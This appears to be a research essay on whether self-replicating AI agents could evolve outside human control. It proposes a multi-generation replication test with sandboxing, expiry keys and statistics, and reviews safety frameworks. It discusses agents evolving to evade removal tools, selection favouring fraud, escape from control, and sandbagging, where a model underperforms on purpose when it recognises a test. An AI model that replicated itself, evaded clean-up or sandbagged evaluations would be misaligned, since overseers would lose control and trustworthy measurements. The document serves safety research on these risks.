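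He says the conditions are more plausible in controlled populations of small models, and doesn't claim that the commercial market meets them. In his experiment, selection among very small language models produced a weak but persistent trend towards fewer prediction errors. The selection rule favoured better predictions, so the trend isn't evidence of whether models would become better at spreading.

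### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that earned money, rented its own computer and paid for its copies would be harder to classify. Its customers would affect how many copies it could afford but wouldn't decide when it reproduced.

Suppose an agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B and pays $30 a day for its machine, which is within Air and colleagues' estimated range. It earns $40 a day from small programming jobs, saves the other $10 and starts a copy each time it has saved $100. If every copy earns the same, the population doubles every ten days. A variant with a better prompt earns $50 a day, so it can start a copy every five days. After 60 days, one ordinary agent would have become 64 agents and one agent with the better prompt would have become 4,096, if there were enough work for all of them.

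The customers pay for a finished job and don't know that their money will produce another agent. These agents are feral by Boudry and Friederich's test of who controls reproduction. But their success depends on satisfying people, which Boudry and Friederich see as a reason why selection in a market need not produce selfish AI. House cats are similar in that people feed them, but most cats choose their own mates. Biologists often consider them only partly domesticated.

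The traits that evolved would depend on how the agents earned money. If customers could check the work, selection would favour useful agents. If fraud paid $50 a day and honest work paid $40, selection would favour fraud, even if no person wanted this and no agent had a drive to survive. Human control would then depend on customers, payment companies and server owners noticing the problem and cutting the agents off.

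To show that AI agents were evolving by natural selection, someone would have to check the agents' accounts, because a command for funding offspring in their program would not be enough evidence. The accounts would need to show that customers, not the developer, had paid for each new agent, and that the offspring had gone on to fund copies of their own. A developer who topped up the accounts would be choosing how many agents could reproduce.

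### What would settle the disagreement

Boudry disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mainly about how close AI is to evolving outside human control and how well people could contain it once it did. Boudry expects some AI to escape eventually, accepts that it could evolve, and agrees that attempts to remove it would favour copies that are hard to remove. The other three accept that AI has not yet begun to evolve outside human control.

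People would have lost control of an agent population's reproduction if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, stayed above 1 for several generations after the owners of the machines started removing copies, and nobody was restarting the agents or writing new versions. A single escaped agent would not be enough to show this, and neither would a large outbreak that lasted until someone noticed it.

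Researchers could test whether the population was also evolving to resist removal by running the original clean-up tool on saved founders and later descendants, using the same kind of machine for both. Suppose the tool removed 90% of the founders but only 50% of the descendants, and the offspring of the most resistant agents were also harder to remove than other offspring. That would be strong evidence of the process that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. If several outbreaks grew quickly at first but all died out once removal began, that would support Boudry's view that people can keep control.

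A population might also survive at a low level for years, as many computer viruses do. Boudry's forecast allows for this, so it would be refuted only if the number of infected machines kept rising even as defenders updated their tools.

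## How to run a multi-generation test

Earlier experiments each provide part of a full test. The four-machine chain ran without help but could not branch. Hintze's population evolved by natural selection, but its models could do little except write out their own program. Pilgrim and colleagues compared their market with populations whose parents were chosen at random, but their software made all the copies. The following protocol combines these parts, though none of these studies proposes the whole design.

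### The protocol

1. Write down what the replicator is and what counts as help. For example, the agent might have to copy its harness, prompt and memory, while the laboratory supplies the machines and a shared model server. Anything else that people or their software do for a copy is help. This includes repairs by an AI assistant, since Claude Opus 5.5 ran all of Hintze's experiments and a similar assistant could fix a broken copy unnoticed.
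2. Isolate the agents and decide what will stop the test. Hintze's models had no network access, could write only to their own folders and could not start other programs. Agents that copy themselves do have to start programs, so they need a closed network of virtual machines. The test should stop if an agent tries to reach an outside address or if the population exceeds a set size.
3. Start with several founder variants, each with its own tag in a file that the model never sees. If all the founders are identical, selection has nothing to act on until a useful change appears.
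4. Give every generation the same machines, number of attempts and computing budget. Hintze measured the budget in arithmetic operations because running time depends on the hardware and how busy it is. Equipment failures need a separate count. A memory failure on the computer cluster cost 39 of Hintze's 100 founders their offspring and lowered the first fitness figure.
5. Forbid human repair, and count any copy that somebody does repair as the founder of a new lineage.
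6. Record each birth from outside the agents, along with every failed attempt and refusal.
7. Continue for a number of generations fixed in advance, unless the safety rule ends the test.
8. Test saved founders and their descendants side by side in an environment that is new to both.

Fixing the number of generations in advance prevents researchers from stopping at a lucky moment. Suppose half of 20 agents start with a useless change and a program picks parents at random. The chance that at least three quarters of the agents have the change in generation 5 is roughly 20%. If researchers can keep going until the change becomes that common, their chance of seeing it happen is about 60%. Hintze reported the block-catching lineage only up to step 107, when it first reached a perfect score, so the results don't show whether it kept that score.

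The safety rule also has to work faster than the agents can copy themselves. OpenAI can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. That would be fast enough for agents that need 50 minutes to make a copy, but an agent made of small text files might copy itself several times in 35 seconds. If the rule cuts a run short, researchers should report the run as unfinished, since its last generation had no chance to reproduce.

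### What to report for each generation

| Measure | Wrong conclusion if researchers leave it out |
|---|---|
| Fertile share: the share of running copies that make a running copy of their own | Copies that answer messages but can't reproduce count as successes |
| R, with its 95% interval | A few lucky founders look like a population that can sustain itself |
| Generation time | A population that doubles in an hour looks no more urgent than one that doubles in a week |
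| Copy fidelity, separately for each part | A useful prompt that agents copy badly looks useless |
| Heritability of each modification | An advantage that comes from a fast machine looks inherited |
| Change in each modification's frequency | A note looks successful because more agents have it, when the whole population has grown |
| Performance on the original task | Agents that copy themselves well but no longer do their job look improved |

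The interval for R can be wide even when every agent reproduces in the same conditions. If 20 unrelated agents leave an average of 1.5 fertile copies, with a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.9.

Researchers can easily underestimate R in a test with a fixed number of places. If 20 agents replace 20 agents in every generation, each leaves one successor on average, however many copies it makes. Researchers should therefore count the running copies before removing the surplus, and let a sample of the surplus copies try to reproduce in separate containers.

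For a modification that an agent either has or lacks, the usual regression of offspring on parents becomes a subtraction:

h² = share of carriers' copies that have it − share of other agents' copies that have it

If 95% of carriers' copies have a note and 10% of other agents' copies have it, because some agents write it for themselves, h² is 0.85. If 95% of copies in both groups have the note, h² is zero. Almost every agent then has the note, but a copy is equally likely to have it whether or not its parent did.

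### A worked trial

To test whether a note telling the agent to check for free disk space spreads by natural selection, researchers can compare it with a note of similar length that should not affect copying, such as one telling the agent to write dates with the day first.

Each population has 20 founders. Five have neither note, five have only the disk note, five have only the date note and five have both. An agent with the disk note is therefore no more likely than any other to have the date note, so the date note has no built-in advantage.

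Every agent gets three attempts to copy itself to simulated machines, some of which have nearly full disks. If an attempt succeeds 40% of the time without the disk note and 60% with it, agents make an average of 1.2 running copies without the note and 1.8 with it, so the first generation makes about 30 copies. Software holds the new copies until every parent has finished, draws 20 at random regardless of their notes, and shuts down the rest. The test runs for five rounds of copying.

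In a second set of populations, the agents do the same work, but the number of copies they make has no effect on the next generation. Each agent prepares a package of files for its copy before its first attempt. The software then draws 20 agents at random, with repeats allowed, and installs their packages. If a package doesn't run, the software keeps it in the draw and passes it on unchanged, because otherwise this group would still select against broken copies.

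If all copies keep their parents' notes and nobody else writes them, the expected results are:

| Populations | Disk note, start → generation 5 | Date note, start → generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own copies compete for places | 50% → about 88% | 50% → 50% |
| Software picks parents at random | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

The 88% follows from the 1.5-fold advantage. The ratio of agents with the disk note to those without it starts at 1 to 1 and grows by half each generation, so after five generations it is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1.

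These figures are averages. With random parents, the typical drift over five generations is about 24 percentage points, so one population could easily end with either note at 30% or 70%. Using ten populations of each kind would reduce the typical error in each average to about 7.5 points. The expected gap of 38 points between the two kinds would be about 3.6 times its typical error. With only three populations of each kind, the gap would be about twice its typical error, which is barely enough.

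If the disk note became equally common in both kinds of population, the agents would probably be writing it themselves. If the date note spread in a few of the competing populations and declined in others, the cause could be drift or hitchhiking. But a rise in its average frequency across all ten would suggest that the date note isn't neutral. It might, for example, make the logs easier for the next agent to read.

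After the fifth round, researchers test saved founders and descendants on machines with plenty of disk space but slow connections. If the descendants' advantage came only from checking the disk, it should disappear there. If it remains, something else in their files has changed, and removal and transplant tests can help find it. Both groups should also repeat the job the founders did well at the start, such as a set of small programming tasks.

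The full trial needs up to 6,000 copying attempts. At 45 minutes each, the midpoint of the Palisade tests, they would take 4,500 hours, or a little over nine days with 20 running at a time. Agents that copy only text files and share a model server would need much less time.

### How many chains are enough

A simpler test follows separate chains and counts how many reach generation 3. Suppose none of 20 chains does. If each had the same chance *p* of getting there, the probability that all 20 would fail is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest *p* that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result is

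p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so the 95% upper bound is about 14%. That is for the whole chain. If all three steps are equally difficult, each could still succeed 52% of the time, since 0.52³ is about 0.14. For Qwen3.6-27B, with its 33% success rate per attempt and one attempt per copy, 20 chains would all fail almost half the time (48%).

| Chains, none of which reaches generation 3 | 95% upper bound on the chance of reaching it |
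|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound applies only to the prompt, harness and machines in the test, so even 299 failed chains would not rule out success with a better prompt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats a one-off test of a leading model as a lower bound on its abilities, because the model may do more with better software and prompts.

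The calculation also requires the chains to be independent, so each has to start from the founder's original files on freshly reset machines. Copies within one lineage aren't independent, because they inherit any earlier errors. For example, if a founder gives its first copy a startup script that points to the wrong folder, all that copy's descendants may fail for the same reason.

Suppose the 20 chains branch from only four generation 1 copies, five from each. A standard correction for related samples is

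effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of chains, m is the number that share a parent, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 chains are worth about 6.7 independent ones and the upper bound rises to roughly 36%. If chains with the same parent always succeed or fail together, there are really four trials, and the bound is 53%.

Successes inherited from a common ancestor also count only once. The 88 working models at the end of Hintze's fixed-budget experiment inherited their two mutations from a common ancestor, so they are one example of these mutations taking over, not 88. In the worked trial, the sample size is therefore ten populations of each kind, not the hundreds of agents in them.

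Separate chains started from the same founder are independent trials of that founder, but they don't show how other founders would perform. To test that, researchers also have to vary the prompt and the model.

### Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment

In a letter published in PNAS in July 2026, Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI systems. They argue that regulators should examine the whole agent, including its memory and tools, and ask whether it can form a lineage. The assessment would cover five properties. The last column of the table, which is not part of their proposal, gives a measurement that could quantify each property.

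| Property | What the assessment would look for | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system creates new instances of itself | Fertile share and R |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist | Copy fidelity and heritability |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools or self-modification | Share of copies that differ from their parents |
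| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market success, survival or evasion | Change in frequency, compared with random parents |
| Access to the outside | Browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's workflows | How often an agent obtains a machine for its copy |

Rana and Singh would require developers of "high-impact" agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and settings. They would also make release depend on six conditions:

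- The agent can't obtain cloud computers by itself.
- It can't deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant has a digital signature that its developer can revoke.
- It runs in a sandbox.
- An independent system logs its high-risk actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, specified beforehand, in conditions different from those it was trained in.

The letter calls these conditions thresholds, but none of them includes a number. It does not define a high-impact agent, describe a test procedure, or say how many of the five properties a system needs before the controls apply. The required number matters because an ordinary coding assistant may have four of the properties if it keeps notes, rewrites those notes, has access to a command line, and competes on benchmarks. It still can't form a lineage by itself if a person starts every copy.

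Their main example, *Continual Harness*, has the same problem. As Rana and Singh describe it, a single agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and has no offspring. It shows that useful changes can persist, which is only part of what evolution requires.

A regulator could set a numerical threshold for R, for example by requiring the upper end of its 95% interval to stay below 1 when agents have a stated number of machines and attempts. To choose the number of machines and attempts, the regulator would have to estimate how long an escaped agent might survive and how many machines it could reach.

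### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories, such as cybersecurity, which have thresholds that require safeguards, and research categories, which do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category because it did not consider the threat model mature enough. The framework therefore defines replication but sets no threshold for it, and the definition does not mention whether copies can make further copies.

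OpenAI's definition is also narrow in two ways. An agent must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that reproduced for ten generations without doing such harm would not meet it. The definition also excludes replication that depends on an ability from a tracked category. Agents that spread by breaking into computers, as in the Palisade tests, would probably count under cybersecurity, where the thresholds concern attacks rather than lineages.

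One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking an ability is that evaluations can measure it. A multi-generation test could help self-replication meet this criterion, though it would still have to meet the other four.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers loss of control in three tiers, the highest of which includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI does not mention replication or descendants in any tier, and it calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

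These texts may soon change. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* was coming. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing version to assess the company's new model.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has sections on risk reports and their external review. A developer could publish the results of a multi-generation test in such a report, and outside reviewers could check the birth records.

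### Precautions

Using small models is the simplest precaution. Most of Hintze's models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters and couldn't do anything useful outside the sandbox. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes an even more limited population of 1,000 small networks. Each network's genome was a string of ones and zeros that the system translated into Python code, and copying errors caused mutations. A network's fertility depended on how well it recognised handwritten digits. Such networks can't spread by themselves, but an outside score decides which ones reproduce.

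Tests of language-model agents need stronger barriers. The closed network should have no connection to the internet, and the agents should pay for simulated machines with simulated money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxes with monitoring and with safeguards that block dangerous actions, so that the model is still controlled if one of them fails. Monitoring has a substantial overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20% of computing power for OpenAI's new system.

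Copies should also expire. The model server could give each agent a key that works for one day and issue no keys after generation 5. The expiry date must not be in the files that agents copy, because selection would then favour any copy that lost or changed it. Some of Hintze's populations switched off their own mutations in a similar way, though nobody intended it.

Researchers also have to decide what to publish. Hintze printed the founders' full genomes and plans to release the code, which is reasonable for models that catch simulated blocks. But Hintze warns that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach". If a trial produces a prompt that makes capable agents spread faster, researchers could publish the measurements and the original founder but show the prompt only to reviewers. Withholding the prompt would make the result harder to reproduce. Hintze's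 paper ends by asking AI models that read it not to make themselves evolve, but experiments should not rely on models following that request.

### What a safe test leaves out

Each precaution makes the test less realistic. The safest models to test are also the least able to copy themselves, so their failures don't show what a stronger model would do. Agents that share a model server don't have to move weights, the step at which many of the Palisade runs failed. In the worked trial, copies wait for each other before starting, so copying faster brings no advantage. Copies also expire, so being able to survive longer brings no advantage either.

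The largest difference between the test and conditions outside it is the supply of machines, as in the Palisade tests. The test can show that a note doubles an agent's number of copies under certain conditions, but it can't predict whether a population would grow elsewhere.

It also leaves out the people who would try to remove the agents. Researchers could add a simulated clean-up tool, but selection would then favour agents that evade it, which is a dangerous trait. They could reduce the risk by giving the tool a weakness that real security software doesn't have, so that the agents' way of evading it wouldn't work elsewhere.

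A capable model may also recognise the test and behave differently, so a low R could mean that the agents can't reproduce well or that they chose not to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists this problem, which it calls sandbagging, as another research category. It recommends either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.

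Tests of separate skills can fill some of these gaps without anyone releasing a complete replicator. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues also found that on the hardest versions of their tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 9 of the 20 task groups, compared with 15 overall. Researchers could use such results to set the difficulty of each step in a multi-generation simulation. They would need success rates for single attempts, because a model with a 50% chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts has only about a 7% chance on each.
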